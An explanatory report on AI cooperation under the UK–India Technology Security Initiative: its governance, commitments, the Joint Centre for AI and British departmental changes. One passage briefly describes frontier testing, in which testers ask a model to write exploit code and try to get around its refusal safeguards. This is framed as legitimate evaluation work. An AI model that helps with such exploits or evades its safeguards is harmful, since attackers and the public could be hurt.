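# AI cooperation under the UK–India Technology Security Initiative

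## What is the Technology Security Initiative, and who runs it?

The Technology Security Initiative (TSI) is an arrangement between the United Kingdom and India to cooperate on seven technologies: telecoms, critical minerals, semiconductors, artificial intelligence, quantum technology, biotechnology and health technology, and advanced materials. The two governments launched it in July 2024. Their national security advisers coordinate it, and ministries on both sides carry out the work.

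The two countries launched the initiative during the first official visit to India by David Lammy, then British foreign secretary, on 24 and 25 July 2024. According to ABC News' *India and UK launch tech initiative*, they announced it late on 24 July, and Lammy met Prime Minister Narendra Modi, Foreign Minister Subrahmanyam Jaishankar and Ajit Doval, India's national security adviser. Lammy's Labour Party had won a general election less than three weeks earlier and wanted to "reset and relaunch" relations with India, chiefly by reviving trade talks that had gone through 13 rounds without a result.

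Planning for the TSI began before the new government took office. Before the launch, Eastern Eye's *NSA Barrow holds talks with Indian counterpart Doval* reported that Doval and Tim Barrow, then his British counterpart, had discussed it in New Delhi as a planned "major bilateral mechanism". Given the dates, it seems that officials prepared the TSI under the Conservatives and Labour ministers launched it.

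### Where the design came from

Much of the TSI's subject matter comes from the India–UK Roadmap 2030, a broad programme that Boris Johnson's government agreed with India in 2021. *The UK and India sign a new Technology Security Initiative*, by the trade association techUK, lists trade, technology, health, climate, defence and security among the roadmap's themes. For the TSI, the two governments took the technology part, narrowed it to seven fields and gave it more senior leadership. They also kept several existing dialogues and widened their mandates.

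The leadership model came from India's arrangement with the United States. In January 2023 Doval and Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, launched the initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET), a programme of technology cooperation that the two advisers led themselves. (The Biden administration later dated the launch to 2022, in the White House's *The United States and India Committed to Strengthening Strategic Technology Partnership* (2025).)

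On the way home from Washington, Doval stopped in London to see Barrow. Chaudhuri, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2025) write in *The India-United Kingdom Technology and Security Initiative* that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, broke with protocol by dropping in on the meeting, and that the British told the Indian team they found the iCET structure attractive. The four writers worked at Carnegie India, a think tank that hosts a technology summit jointly with India's foreign ministry, and their account seems to come from the Indian side. It is plausible because the two initiatives have similar structures. They count the TSI and iCET as the only two technology arrangements that India's national security adviser leads. iCET was renamed TRUST in February 2025, and Doval was still discussing it with US Secretary of State Marco Rubio in May 2026, according to News On AIR's *NSA Doval, US Secretary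 of State Rubio discuss defence, security* (2026).

The TSI differs in substance from iCET, its American counterpart. Nachiappan and Tanwar, in *Exploring New Frontiers*, a National University of Singapore brief written a week after the launch, point out that the TSI has no clear defence component, whereas iCET committed the US and India to producing military equipment together. The TSI gives more room to technical standards and internet rules. Nachiappan and Tanwar also see China as the unstated reason for all these arrangements, since the partners want to limit China's technology industry and depend less on supplies from China or Taiwan. The TSI's founding text doesn't mention China, so this is their interpretation, though a common-sense one.

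Political backing may be another difference. Biden and Modi had both taken a personal interest in iCET, while it seemed to Chaudhuri and colleagues that administrators were driving the TSI. They could find no clear statement of why the two countries were pursuing it, and they worried that it would become one more science link like those both countries have with many others. They had held a closed discussion with sixty participants and further interviews in London and New Delhi. But they were writing in May 2025, before Modi and Keir Starmer, Sunak's successor, exchanged visits later that year.

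### How the machinery works

The initiative's founding text is the UK government's *UK-India Technology Security Initiative factsheet*, published on 25 July 2024. The two countries' national security advisers choose the priority areas and identify where progress in one field depends on another, as AI depends on advanced chips. Their deputies review progress every six months. The initiative is also meant to give industry and universities a channel to help shape the programme.

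A separate mechanism, under India's Ministry of External Affairs and the British government, is supposed to promote trade in the seven technologies and resolve licensing problems. Many of these technologies have both military and civilian uses, so a British company or university may need an export licence before it can share its work with an Indian partner. Academics told Chaudhuri and colleagues that the rules are especially hard on universities, which cannot get a licence in advance for an unfinished technology whose end use is still unclear. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommended a strategic trade dialogue like the one under iCET, which India's foreign secretary and American undersecretaries led. Their recommendation suggests the TSI's own mechanism was not yet serving this purpose in May 2025.

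Below the advisers and their deputies, each technology has lead ministries. The UK government's factsheet assigns them as follows.

| Technology | Indian lead | British lead in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | Department of Telecommunications | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) |
| Critical minerals | Ministry of Mines | Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office; Department for Energy Security and Net Zero |
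| Semiconductors | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) | DSIT |
| Artificial intelligence | MeitY | DSIT |
| Quantum | Department of Science and Technology | DSIT |
| Biotechnology and health technology | Department of Biotechnology | DSIT |
| Advanced materials | Department of Science and Technology | DSIT |

On AI, DSIT worked with MeitY. They already had a standing forum, the Strategic Tech Dialogue, and the governments widened its mandate to include the TSI's AI commitments.

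It is unclear how regularly the review cycle has run. The deputies first met in London at the end of January 2025, six months after the launch, as scheduled. Chaudhuri and colleagues report this meeting, as does Barad's *UK-India Technology Security Initiative* (2025). In July 2025 both governments marked the first anniversary by reaffirming their commitment, according to The Tribune's *India, UK mark one year of Tech Security Initiative*.

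The advisers themselves met in New Delhi on 23 April 2026, when Doval received Jonathan Powell, Barrow's successor. News On AIR's *NSA Ajit Doval meets his counterpart from UK, Jonathan Powell* (2026) called the meeting the annual India–UK Strategic Dialogue. Five days later, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, told Parliament that Powell had led talks on the TSI in Delhi the week before. Narayan said the two sides had agreed that the next phase must put business engagement and growth first. His speech is in Parallel Parliament's *UK-India Technology Security Initiative Debate* (2026).

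On a half-yearly schedule, the deputies would have held four reviews by December 2026. Narayan did not mention any in that speech, nor did the British government in its India announcement that month. The later reviews may well have taken place without publicity.

### Legal standing and money

British ministers and trade bodies have made the TSI sound firmer than it is. Chris Bryant, then a trade minister, called it a "landmark agreement" in a September 2025 written answer, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Technology* (2025). techUK wrote that the two prime ministers had signed it. In the factsheet, however, the prime ministers "are launching" an initiative, and the governments call it a platform and "a strong signal of intent". The British government published the text as a policy paper, without the signatures, date of entry into force, or procedure for disputes or withdrawal that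 one would expect in a treaty.

The TSI is best understood as a political commitment. Many of its promises are to "explore", "facilitate" or "support" something, so it is hard to tell when a government has broken one. If a project stalls, neither side has a legal remedy under this text. The pressure to deliver comes from the deputies' reviews and any attention the advisers and prime ministers choose to give.

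The factsheet contains no overall budget either, and funding has come project by project. Bryant cited a £7 million joint research programme on future telecoms. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan told the April 2026 debate about an initial £24 million in joint funding for a connectivity and innovation centre, also in telecoms, and £1.5 million for the second phase of an observatory that tracks critical minerals. He gave no figure for the work on AI.

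An obvious weakness of this arrangement is that each project has to win its own funding from bodies with other priorities. Chaudhuri and colleagues heard from people they consulted that such partnerships need stable, long-term money. They proposed that research funders and charitable foundations in both countries create fellowships and grants for the TSI.

### The change of government in Britain

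In July 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister and abolished DSIT, which had been the sole British lead for six of the seven technologies. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, set out where its work would go. AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and the AI Security Institute (the government body that tests advanced models) went to the Cabinet Office, the central department that supports the prime minister. Telecoms went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Science and innovation went to the business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

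Only part of the responsibility for AI moved to the Cabinet Office. Narayan became Minister for Artificial Intelligence jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department, with the right to attend Cabinet, according to the UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026). Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, reports that the business department also took on AI adoption and preparedness, along with frontier and emerging technologies, and questions how much of this the AI minister would oversee day to day.

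In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, Dunlop called the break-up a mistake. She argued that DSIT could consider AI together with other technologies and with digital government, and that three departments with wider briefs would find it much harder to coordinate. Some early evidence supported her worry about disruption. MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) reported that, more than seven weeks after the break-up, the government had still not settled where a few of DSIT's former functions would go. It expected to do so by the end of September.

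For India, the change has been less abrupt than the loss of a lead department might suggest. Lammy left the government, but Narayan, who had answered for the TSI in Parliament in April, kept the AI brief at a higher rank. Powell was still national security adviser in October 2026, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Burnham backs national security adviser amid row over wife’s Palestine Action post* (2026). The national security advisers coordinate the TSI, so the reorganisation left its top level unchanged.

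The Cabinet Office's *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms*, published on 3 December 2026, announced four business pilots as Narayan began a five-day visit to India. It still describes the TSI as the centre of the two countries' technology partnership. Neither this announcement nor the July fact sheet specifies which British department is now MeitY's counterpart in the Strategic Tech Dialogue. For AI, it is most likely the Cabinet Office. Semiconductors, which the dialogue also covers, may well have gone to the business department, in which case MeitY now has two British counterparts instead of one.

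### Four kinds of work on AI

Governments use the words "safe" and "responsible" loosely about AI, including in the TSI. Four terms help distinguish different activities.

- **Frontier AI** means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.
- **Frontier testing** means measuring what those models can do and how well their safeguards hold, before or after release.
- **Responsible AI** means work on fairness, bias, transparency and accountability in AI systems that people already use.
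- **AI assurance** means checking and documenting that a deployed AI system behaves as its users and regulators require.

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan. A researcher in responsible AI would ask whether the model turns down women, or people from a certain district, more often than other applicants who are just as likely to repay. An assurance company might run the same comparison for the bank, check the model against the regulator's rules, write up the results and keep monitoring the system. The model could be quite simple, and both would mainly need access to the bank's system and data.

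A frontier tester would want to know whether a new general-purpose model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. The tester might ask the model to find a flaw in a piece of software and write code that exploits it, then try to get around the safeguards that should make the model refuse. This takes security expertise and, if the model is unreleased, the developer's permission. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told Parliament in *Letter AI Security Institute* that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

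Assurance and frontier-model testing can overlap. One of the pilots the Cabinet Office announced in December 2026 pairs Disseqt AI, a British assurance company, with the Indian financial technology firm CRED to try out new ways of stress-testing, monitoring and governing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Those agents may well run on a frontier model, but the pilot is still assurance because Disseqt will be checking how they behave in a company's own use. A frontier tester would examine what the underlying model could do, whoever used it.

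## What have the two governments agreed to do together on AI?

Nearly everything the two governments have agreed on AI concerns research, responsible AI or business use. They made their most detailed list of commitments when they launched the initiative in July 2024. In 2025 they published two statements and a long-term plan, Vision 2035, in which the AI work narrowed to a joint research centre and a few commercial uses. Their trade agreement, in force since July 2026, added legally binding but limited cooperation on new technologies. Testing of frontier AI models does not appear in the 2024 factsheet, Vision 2035 or the prime ministers' joint statement of October 2025.

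### The commitments of July 2024

The AI section of the UK government's factsheet begins with a shared aim of "safe, responsible, human-centric and trustworthy AI". The two governments also wanted more "interoperability" between their AI governance frameworks, meaning that each country's rules should work alongside the other's. A company selling a lending model in both countries, for example, might be able to give British and Indian regulators the same documents about how it checked the model. The factsheet has no detail on which rules officials would try to align.

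The eight bullet points that follow use verbs of very different strength. Anyone can check a year later whether a government has launched a programme, but a single meeting might be enough to "explore" an idea. The table sorts the AI commitments roughly from firmest to loosest.

| Verb in the factsheet | What the governments undertook on AI |
|---|---|
| Launch | Nothing |
| Establish | A mechanism for collaboration and policy exchange on applications of AI |
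| Commission | A report by a group of experts on areas for targeted collaboration |
| Ensure | A successful Indian chairmanship of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) in 2024 |
| Equip | Researchers, officials and industry with the skills to find and reduce bias, through joint challenges, a shared platform and a conference |
| Build on | Work by four universities, leading to recommendations for a joint Centre for Responsible AI |
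| Work together more closely | Diplomacy on AI in the G20, GPAI and the United Nations |
| Facilitate | Trade missions for companies developing critical technologies with business uses |
| Support | New partnerships between research organisations |
| Promote | Cooperation between British AI centres, such as the Alan Turing Institute, and Indian institutions |
| Explore | Knowledge sharing on machine learning models, applications and data governance |

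The governments did use "launch" for other technologies. They promised to launch a joint telecoms research programme in 2024 and listed the bodies that would support it. They also promised to launch a partnership on engineering biology, the design of living cells for practical purposes. They said they would set up a critical minerals observatory and named the three institutions that would lead it. The AI plans were probably less advanced than these when officials wrote the text.

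Links with AI centres still seem to have been at an early stage in May 2025, when a Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper by Chaudhuri and colleagues mentioned them among the "pathways" the two sides had discussed. The paper also notes that a fair amount of TSI work had begun before the formal launch, so the initiative's newness doesn't fully explain the slower start on AI.

The verb "equip" sounds vague, but the governments attached three things to it that an outsider could look for. The first was a series of joint bias-detection challenges, in which organisers might give teams the same lending model and score them on how well they find the groups it treats unfairly. The second was a platform where British and Indian researchers would develop and test ways of reducing bias. The third was a conference on AI bias, which the two countries would host together. This is the factsheet's most concrete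 passage on AI, and all of it concerns responsible AI.

In 2024 the two governments agreed to build on work that four universities were already completing: the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, the University of Southampton and the University of Oxford. That work would lead to recommendations, which would supply "building blocks" for a joint Centre for Responsible AI made up of experts from universities and industry. The governments did not commit to opening the centre, so they could have kept their promise in full without creating one.

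Other commitments mostly extended links that the two countries already had. The new research partnerships would add to existing programmes that used AI, including the UK-India Education Research Initiative and a partnership on weather and climate science. The expert report was meant to identify where further collaboration on AI would be worthwhile, which suggests the governments had not yet decided what they most wanted to do together.

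The first commitment on the list was diplomatic. Britain agreed to help India make a success of its 2024 term as chair of GPAI, an intergovernmental group that works on the responsible use of AI. Only about five months of that term were left when the governments published the commitment. The factsheet's introduction also described a separate dialogue on technology governance, which covered digital technical standards and how the internet is run. The governments did not mention AI as a topic of that dialogue, though it could have come up.

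AI also appears briefly under biotechnology, where the two sides agreed to "exchange insights as appropriate" on tools such as machine learning.

### Safety and testing in the 2024 text

On AI safety, the two governments welcomed the outcomes of the UK's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments including India's discussed the risks of frontier AI. In the same sentence, they welcomed the outcomes of India's GPAI summit.

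The TSI names the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, but not the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Officials could easily have included the latter. Britain had announced it around the time of the Bletchley summit, about eight months before the TSI began, and it belonged to DSIT, the British department in charge of the TSI's AI work. The TSI also doesn't mention evaluating AI models for dangerous abilities. The word "test" occurs once in its AI section, in reference to tools for finding and reducing bias.

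The two governments may still have discussed the institute. The public document is short and covers seven technologies, and governments often leave security work out of such documents. The promise to explore knowledge sharing on machine learning models is also broad enough to cover frontier testing if both governments wanted it to. But it is the loosest promise on the list, and neither government could cite the text to show that the other was obliged to do any testing.

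### The first anniversary and Vision 2035

The governments reviewed the TSI on 24 July 2025, when Modi was in London, and the British government issued a statement for its first anniversary. By then they had reached one milestone on AI, the first UK–India Conference on AI, held in Bengaluru in February 2025. The conference advanced responsible AI, according to a news agency report on the statement in The Tribune. It was very likely the conference on bias that the governments had promised a year earlier, with a wider subject.

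The milestones in that account do not include the bias challenges, the shared platform or the expert report. These may still have been under way, since a list of highlights leaves out unfinished work. There was more progress to report in other technologies. Telecoms had the £7 million research programme, and a British and an Indian laboratory were working together on networks that combine equipment from different suppliers. The minerals observatory had finished its first phase and had £1.8 million for its second (Narayan later put that figure at £1.5 million).

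The governments planned a joint AI centre to promote what The Tribune called "trusted AI innovations", and a connectivity centre that would work on AI in telecoms. By then they were presenting the whole initiative in commercial terms. In the statement, they praised the TSI's potential to "generate investment across the entire technology value chain".

Modi and Starmer endorsed Vision 2035 on the same day. It sets out aims for the next ten years in trade, technology, defence, climate and education. The UK Government (2025) published it as *India-UK Vision 2035*, and the Indian prime minister's office, PMIndia (2025), published it too. Of the TSI's seven technologies, telecoms, AI and critical minerals are the current focus in Vision 2035, while work on semiconductors, quantum, biotechnology and advanced materials is mostly for later. AI had therefore become a higher priority within the TSI.

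Under *India-UK Vision 2035* (2025), published in full on Modi's website, the two countries would "boost economic growth" through a joint AI centre that promotes "trusted real world AI innovations and widespread adoption". They would also work together on "open source solutions", meaning software whose code others can use and change, so that British and Indian businesses could build products on it. Neither adoption nor open source appears in the AI section of the 2024 factsheet.

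Vision 2035 leaves out much of the 2024 list, including bias, compatible AI rules, the Alan Turing Institute and joint diplomacy on AI. It is more specific on telecoms, where it names two international bodies in which the governments would work together on 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. The governments wrote that Vision 2035 builds on the TSI, and a ten-year plan for the whole relationship has less room for detail than a factsheet on technology, so the omissions don't show that they cancelled the older AI commitments. The selection does show which parts of the AI work the prime ministers wanted to put forward.

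AI also appears in other parts of Vision 2035, each time as a tool for an industry. In finance, the governments proposed adding AI to the work of the India-UK Financial Partnership. On climate, they listed it with renewables, hydrogen, batteries and carbon capture as a subject for joint work.

The passage closest to AI security is in the part on defence, where the two countries agreed to build "cyber resilience" and to form a partnership under the TSI on the "secure development of emerging technologies". The sentence does not mention AI or testing. Testing whether a frontier model can help someone carry out a cyberattack would fit this description, but "secure development" could equally mean protecting a company's software from thieves.

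Vision 2035 also addresses the licensing problem that Chaudhuri and colleagues raised two months earlier. The governments promised regular Strategic Export and Technology Cooperation Dialogues to deal with licences and export controls, including for emerging technologies. These resemble the strategic trade dialogue that Chaudhuri and colleagues recommended, though officials may have been planning them already.

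### The joint statement of October 2025

Starmer visited India on 8 and 9 October 2025. In the UK Government's *India-UK Joint Statement* (2025), he and Modi welcomed "tangible progress" under the TSI in four fields, including AI, and "expressed happiness at the establishment of" the India–UK Joint Centre for AI. PMIndia's list of results from the visit also includes "Establishment of the India-UK Joint Centre for AI". In both documents, "establishment" could mean that the centre already exists or that the governments have decided to create it.

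The centre's name and purpose had changed several times by then.

| Text | Name | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Factsheet, July 2024 | Centre for Responsible AI | To bring together British and Indian experts from universities and industry |
| Anniversary statement, July 2025 | UK–India joint centre for AI | To promote trusted AI innovations |
| Vision 2035, July 2025 | UK–India joint centre for AI | To boost growth through trusted "real world" innovations and "widespread adoption" |
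| Joint statement, October 2025 | India–UK Joint Centre for AI | To advance "responsible and trustworthy AI" in health, climate, fintech and engineering biology |

The governments dropped "responsible" from the centre's name and added "adoption" in July 2025, then reversed both changes in its description three months later. They probably wanted both and chose the wording to suit the occasion. The four fields matter more because they indicate what the centre would work on: medicine, climate, financial technology and the engineering of living cells. A researcher could study fairness or reliability in any of them without access to an unreleased frontier model.

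The prime ministers gave no budget, location or partner institutions for the centre. They were more specific about biotechnology and telecoms, naming the British and Indian institutions that were signing biotechnology partnerships and announcing the £24 million for the India–UK Connectivity and Innovation Centre.

Part of that telecoms money is for AI. The new centre would help develop an "AI native" network for 6G, designed from the start to have AI run many of its functions. According to the UK Government's *India-UK Connectivity and Innovation Centre* (2025), the funding covers four years and three research themes: AI in telecoms, cybersecurity, and networks that use satellites or aircraft. BT, Ericsson and Nokia planned to contribute to the research directly. The centre's AI research was the only AI work in the October statement with a sum of money attached, but the governments did not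 say how much of the £24 million was for AI.

The prime ministers also announced a new joint investment in a Climate Tech Start-up Fund but did not give the amount. The fund comes under a memorandum of understanding (a written statement of intended cooperation) between the British government and the State Bank of India. It would support entrepreneurs in "frontier sectors such as climate technology and AI".

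The prime ministers' October 2025 statement uses "frontier" twice about technology, once for the sectors the fund supports and once for "frontier technologies" that drive growth and strengthen national security. Both times, the word means new and promising industries, not frontier AI in the sense safety researchers use. The statement mentions neither the UK AI Security Institute nor any Indian counterpart.

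### Meetings and reviews in 2026

Vision 2035 added a level of review above the TSI's own. The Indian external affairs minister and the British foreign secretary are to check progress on the whole plan every year, and they held the first review in June 2026. Ministers from the two countries had already met in February at the AI summit in New Delhi.

The foreign ministers had few ways to measure progress on AI. The governments described Vision 2035 as a plan with "clear strategic goals and milestones" and spoke of "time bound action", but its point on AI has no deadline, budget or target. A reviewer could check whether the joint centre had opened. "Widespread adoption" is much harder to assess, because the governments did not say adoption of what, by whom or compared with what. Companies in both countries would have taken up AI in any case, so a rise in its use would be weak evidence that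 the partnership had worked.

Narayan reported business-first priorities after the national security advisers met in April 2026. These priorities were already in Vision 2035, where the governments tied the AI centre to economic growth.

Two other areas of UK–India cooperation involve technology but are not part of the TSI. The India–UK Science and Innovation Council is an older forum for research cooperation, and Vision 2035 names both it and the TSI as a basis for future work. Officials had planned a meeting for April 2026, and reports about the council followed in October. In September the two governments reached an agreement on digital fraud, which fits another promise in Vision 2035 to cooperate against cybercrime and illicit flows of money. Tackling this kind of fraud is a matter for police, banks and telecoms companies, and is a different task from testing what a frontier model can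 do.

### The trade agreement and what is binding

The British government's labels for these texts suggest which ones carry legal weight. It published the TSI factsheet and Vision 2035 as policy papers, the October 2025 statement as a press release, and the chapters of the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) as an international treaty. The two countries signed CETA during Modi's visit in July 2025, and it came into force on 15 July 2026. Business Wales' *UK-India free trade agreement is now in effect* (2026) put total trade between them at £48 billion in 2025.

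Most of CETA is about ordinary trade, such as tariffs and customs procedures. But Digital Policy Alert's *India* (2026), an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists provisions in the agreement to promote cooperation on emerging technologies, including AI, quantum technologies, immersive technologies and distributed ledgers (shared databases of the kind behind cryptocurrencies).

The chapter on innovation sets up an Innovation Working Group. Its discussions "may cover" future regulation, bringing new technologies to market and the resilience of supply chains, according to the UK Government's *UK-India CETA Chapter 14* (2025). The group could therefore discuss compatible AI rules, which the governments raised in 2024 but left out of Vision 2035, but it does not have to.

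A treaty can bind two countries to very little. India and the UK must create the working group they agreed to, but they do not have to discuss AI there or agree on anything. Trade agreements also often exclude cooperation chapters from their dispute settlement procedures, because it is hard for a panel to judge whether a country has cooperated enough.

The chapter on digital trade may be the more useful part for a company that sells AI, though it hardly depends on AI. The UK Government's *UK-India CETA Chapter 12* describes its purpose as reducing unjustifiable barriers and making the two countries' digital trading systems more compatible, partly by supporting the legal recognition of electronic contracts. For example, a British assurance company that signs up an Indian bank online would want that contract to be valid.

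CETA is a separate agreement and does not give legal force to the AI commitments in the TSI. The promises of a joint centre, bias challenges and open-source tools come from the policy papers and the press release.

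## Does the India–UK Joint Centre for AI exist yet?

The joint centre is the largest of the AI promises, but it may exist only as a label for small projects. Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that the two countries had delivered several projects through it. General web and news searches up to December 2026 found no host institution, director, staff, budget, funding call or named project. Those searches did not directly check the websites of MeitY, the IndiaAI Mission (India's national AI programme) or the four universities behind the original idea, so they may have missed a notice there.

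### The four universities' recommendations

In July 2024 the centre was an idea that depended on recommendations from IIT Madras, the Indian Institute of Science, Southampton and Oxford. The UK government's factsheet gives no author, title or date for the recommendations, and no published version has been found, so it is unclear what they proposed or whether the universities finished them.

Even the subject of the universities' work is uncertain, because the governments described it only as "specific" and "outcome-orientated". The universities may have been designing the centre, including its location and funding. Or they may have been writing about a topic such as bias in lending models, and officials may have thought a centre could take the findings further.

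The closest public trace of work on the centre is a workshop held two months after the launch. RAi UK (2025), a publicly funded network of British researchers in responsible AI, describes a four-day "sandpit" that it ran with IIT Madras's Centre for Responsible AI at Neemrana Fort Palace in India in September 2024. A sandpit is an intensive workshop where researchers from different fields invent projects and form teams. Participants were to start with cultural and demographic differences between India and the UK, then develop ideas and present the best ones to a panel. Several came from Southampton, so at least two of the four universities took part. However, the agenda has no session on designing a joint centre, so there is little reason to think the missing recommendations came from the sandpit.

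IIT Madras's centre has the same name as the one the governments proposed, so a news story about British researchers and "the Centre for Responsible AI" may be about the existing Indian centre. RAi UK calls that centre virtual, meaning that it links researchers without needing its own building. The joint centre could work the same way, so the lack of an address is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. The lack of a budget or a named leader is stronger evidence, because a virtual centre needs both.

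### The Bengaluru conference

It is also unclear who organised the first UK–India Conference on AI, held in Bengaluru in February 2025. In *UK and India Strengthen AI Collaboration Under New Technology Security Initiative*, a blog post for the audit firm BABL AI that he updated in August 2025, Werner (2024) writes that the two nations co-hosted it, but he does not name a ministry or university. This is weak evidence because the update closely follows the British government's anniversary statement, but it fits the 2024 promise to co-host a conference on AI bias.

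Dan Aldridge, a Labour MP, mentioned the event in Parliament in April 2026 and described it as a conference on "AI opportunities", which sounds like a very different topic from bias.

There is no public sign that the conference decided anything about the centre. Five months later, The Tribune reported that the initiative still "aims to establish" it. If delegates in Bengaluru had agreed on a host or a plan, the anniversary would have been a good occasion to announce it. Werner describes the year's progress as groundwork at most.

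### What changed in October 2025

By October 2025 the centre had lost the word "Responsible" from its name and gained four fields: health, climate, fintech and engineering biology.

This changed the centre's purpose. In 2024 the governments defined it by the question of how to make AI responsible, but in 2025 they defined it mainly by where people would use the AI. A study of whether software that screens job applicants discriminates by caste would be typical responsible AI research, but hiring is not one of the four fields. A project to build a tool that reads chest scans would now fit easily, even if fairness were only a small part of the work. The prime ministers kept "responsible and trustworthy" in the description, so a study of whether the tool works equally well for women and men would fit too.

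Neither government seems to have explained the new name. Officials may have wanted to avoid confusion with the centre in Madras. More likely, the name followed the general move towards growth and adoption in Vision 2035, which the governments published when the word first disappeared.

A remark by Modi suggests that the AI centre did not yet exist when the prime ministers' statement referred to its "establishment". According to his office, he said that day, in Hindi, that the two countries had decided to set up an industry guild for critical minerals. PMIndia's list of results from the visit uses "establishment" for both the guild and the AI centre, which appears two lines above it. If the word meant a decision in the guild's case, it probably meant the same for the centre.

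### A centre with published arrangements

The prime ministers announced the India–UK Connectivity and Innovation Centre on the same visit, and there is much more detail about it than about the Joint Centre for AI. The next day the British technology department and India's Department of Telecommunications issued a joint notice on it. According to the UK Government, the Indian department would deliver the centre with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder.

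UKRI's *New initiatives launched during Prime Minister visit to India* adds that UKRI was involved through the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds university research, and Innovate UK, which supports companies. The table compares the two centres using what the governments and UKRI published when they announced them.

| | Connectivity and Innovation Centre | Joint Centre for AI |
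|---|---|---|
| Money | An initial £24 million from the two governments | No published figure |
| Period | Four years | No published period |
| Responsible for delivery | UKRI and India's Department of Telecommunications | No published name |
| Companies | BT, Ericsson and Nokia plan to contribute to the research | No published names |
| Subjects | AI in telecoms, satellite and airborne networks, telecoms cybersecurity | Responsible and trustworthy AI in health, climate, fintech and engineering biology |
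| Host institution and director | No published names | No published names |

The last row shows that a "centre" may not be a physical institution. At its launch, the connectivity centre was closer to a funding programme than to a laboratory with its own director and building. The money was to support research at existing universities and institutes, their partnerships with industry, shared testbeds, and joint work on technical standards. The centre did have £24 million, a fixed term, and bodies accountable for both. Researchers would know to watch UKRI for grant calls, and an MP could ask the funder how the money was spent.

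It is much harder to know whom to ask about the AI centre. In 2025, the obvious British department to ask was DSIT, which no longer exists.

UKRI's account of the visit also includes InnoXchange, a modest exchange programme for start-ups and incubators, but not the Joint Centre for AI. A funder has good reason to publicise its projects during a prime minister's visit, so UKRI probably wasn't paying for the AI centre in October 2025. Another body may have been, or the governments may not have agreed on funding.

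The connectivity centre does some AI research of its own. A mobile operator has to decide from minute to minute how to share radio capacity among users and route traffic around faults. An AI system could predict demand and make many of these decisions automatically, and the two governments want the centre to use such tools to run networks more efficiently and create new services. Its researchers are meant to take university research through laboratory tests and field trials to products. The UK Government expects the main technical and commercial choices for 6G to take shape during the centre's four years, which gives the two countries a reason to work on standards now.

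All of this is AI for a particular industry. Some of it could improve safety in the ordinary sense, for example by making a network harder to attack, but it doesn't involve measuring what a frontier model can do.

### The projects Narayan described

The best evidence that the AI centre exists comes from a parliamentary debate on 28 April 2026, in which two speakers described it differently. Aldridge, who opened the debate, had visited India the month before with the Business and Trade Committee and discussed the initiative with officials from both governments. He said the governments "have agreed to establish" the centre, as though it were still to come, and that it would work on AI in telecoms and telecoms cybersecurity. Those are subjects of the connectivity centre, so he may have confused the two centres.

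Narayan, replying for the government, said that the two countries had "already delivered several joint AI innovation projects" through the joint centre. According to Parallel Parliament, he listed its priority areas as healthcare, climate, energy, agriculture and finance. The list omitted engineering biology, one of the four fields named in October, and added energy and agriculture. He also said that the centre "will" help other sectors, including telecoms, to adopt AI safely. He did not name any project, partner or place.

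A minister's statement to Parliament deserves some weight because ministers are expected to correct their mistakes. Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 29th April 2026* (2026) records that Narayan corrected the funding figure in this speech for the second phase of the critical minerals observatory from £1.5 million to £1.8 million. He did not change the passage on the AI centre, so it seems likely that some real activity lay behind his claim. But without names, outsiders cannot check what the projects produced or whether they would have happened without the centre.

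Less than seven months passed between the prime ministers' statement and the debate. A research funder can easily spend that long inviting applications and choosing winners, so the projects were probably short or had begun earlier under another name.

The UK-India Collaborative AI Innovation Programme for Social Impact fits this description fairly well. The British government and The Dialogue, an Indian technology policy think tank, ran it under the TSI before the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi. The University of Leeds' *Professor Subhajit Basu plays key mentoring role in using AI* describes how British and Indian practitioners developed and tested uses of AI in areas such as health, climate and energy, education and financial inclusion. Selected teams then gave short private demonstrations. The evaluation covered how ready each project was for use, how well the partners worked together,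 its social benefit and how responsibly the team had designed it. Feedback from Basu and other mentors helped decide which teams would appear in a public showcase.

The programme's subjects overlap with most of Narayan's list, though not with agriculture, and the timing fits. But the University of Leeds does not mention the joint centre, so the connection is a guess. If the guess is correct, "delivered" meant that teams had built working demonstrations with some mentoring, which would be useful but much less than most people would expect of a joint research centre.

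Narayan's visit to India in December 2026 was another good opportunity to show what the centre was doing. When he arrived, the Cabinet Office announced four company pilots under a separate scheme, the UK–India AI Adoption Accelerator, and a hackathon for British and Indian students to build "practical, responsible AI tools". The announcement does not mention the joint centre, although the hackathon seems an obvious event for it to run. The omission doesn't prove that the centre has stalled, but it would be surprising if the centre already had several finished projects to show.

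As of December 2026, the two governments had announced the centre and a British minister had credited it with projects, but no public evidence showed that it had its own staff or funding. It could be a label that officials use for several small programmes, or an institution they are still trying to fund. The first seems more likely, because it would explain how projects could appear so quickly without a known host.

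### Is there room for testing advanced models?

The centre's remit would allow some frontier testing, but neither government has said it should do any. Engineering biology is the most promising of the four fields for this work. One of the main worries about frontier models is that they might help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and a centre with biologists and AI researchers could study how much a model would help. But the prime ministers gave the field a more constructive purpose, and Narayan left engineering biology out of his list six months later.

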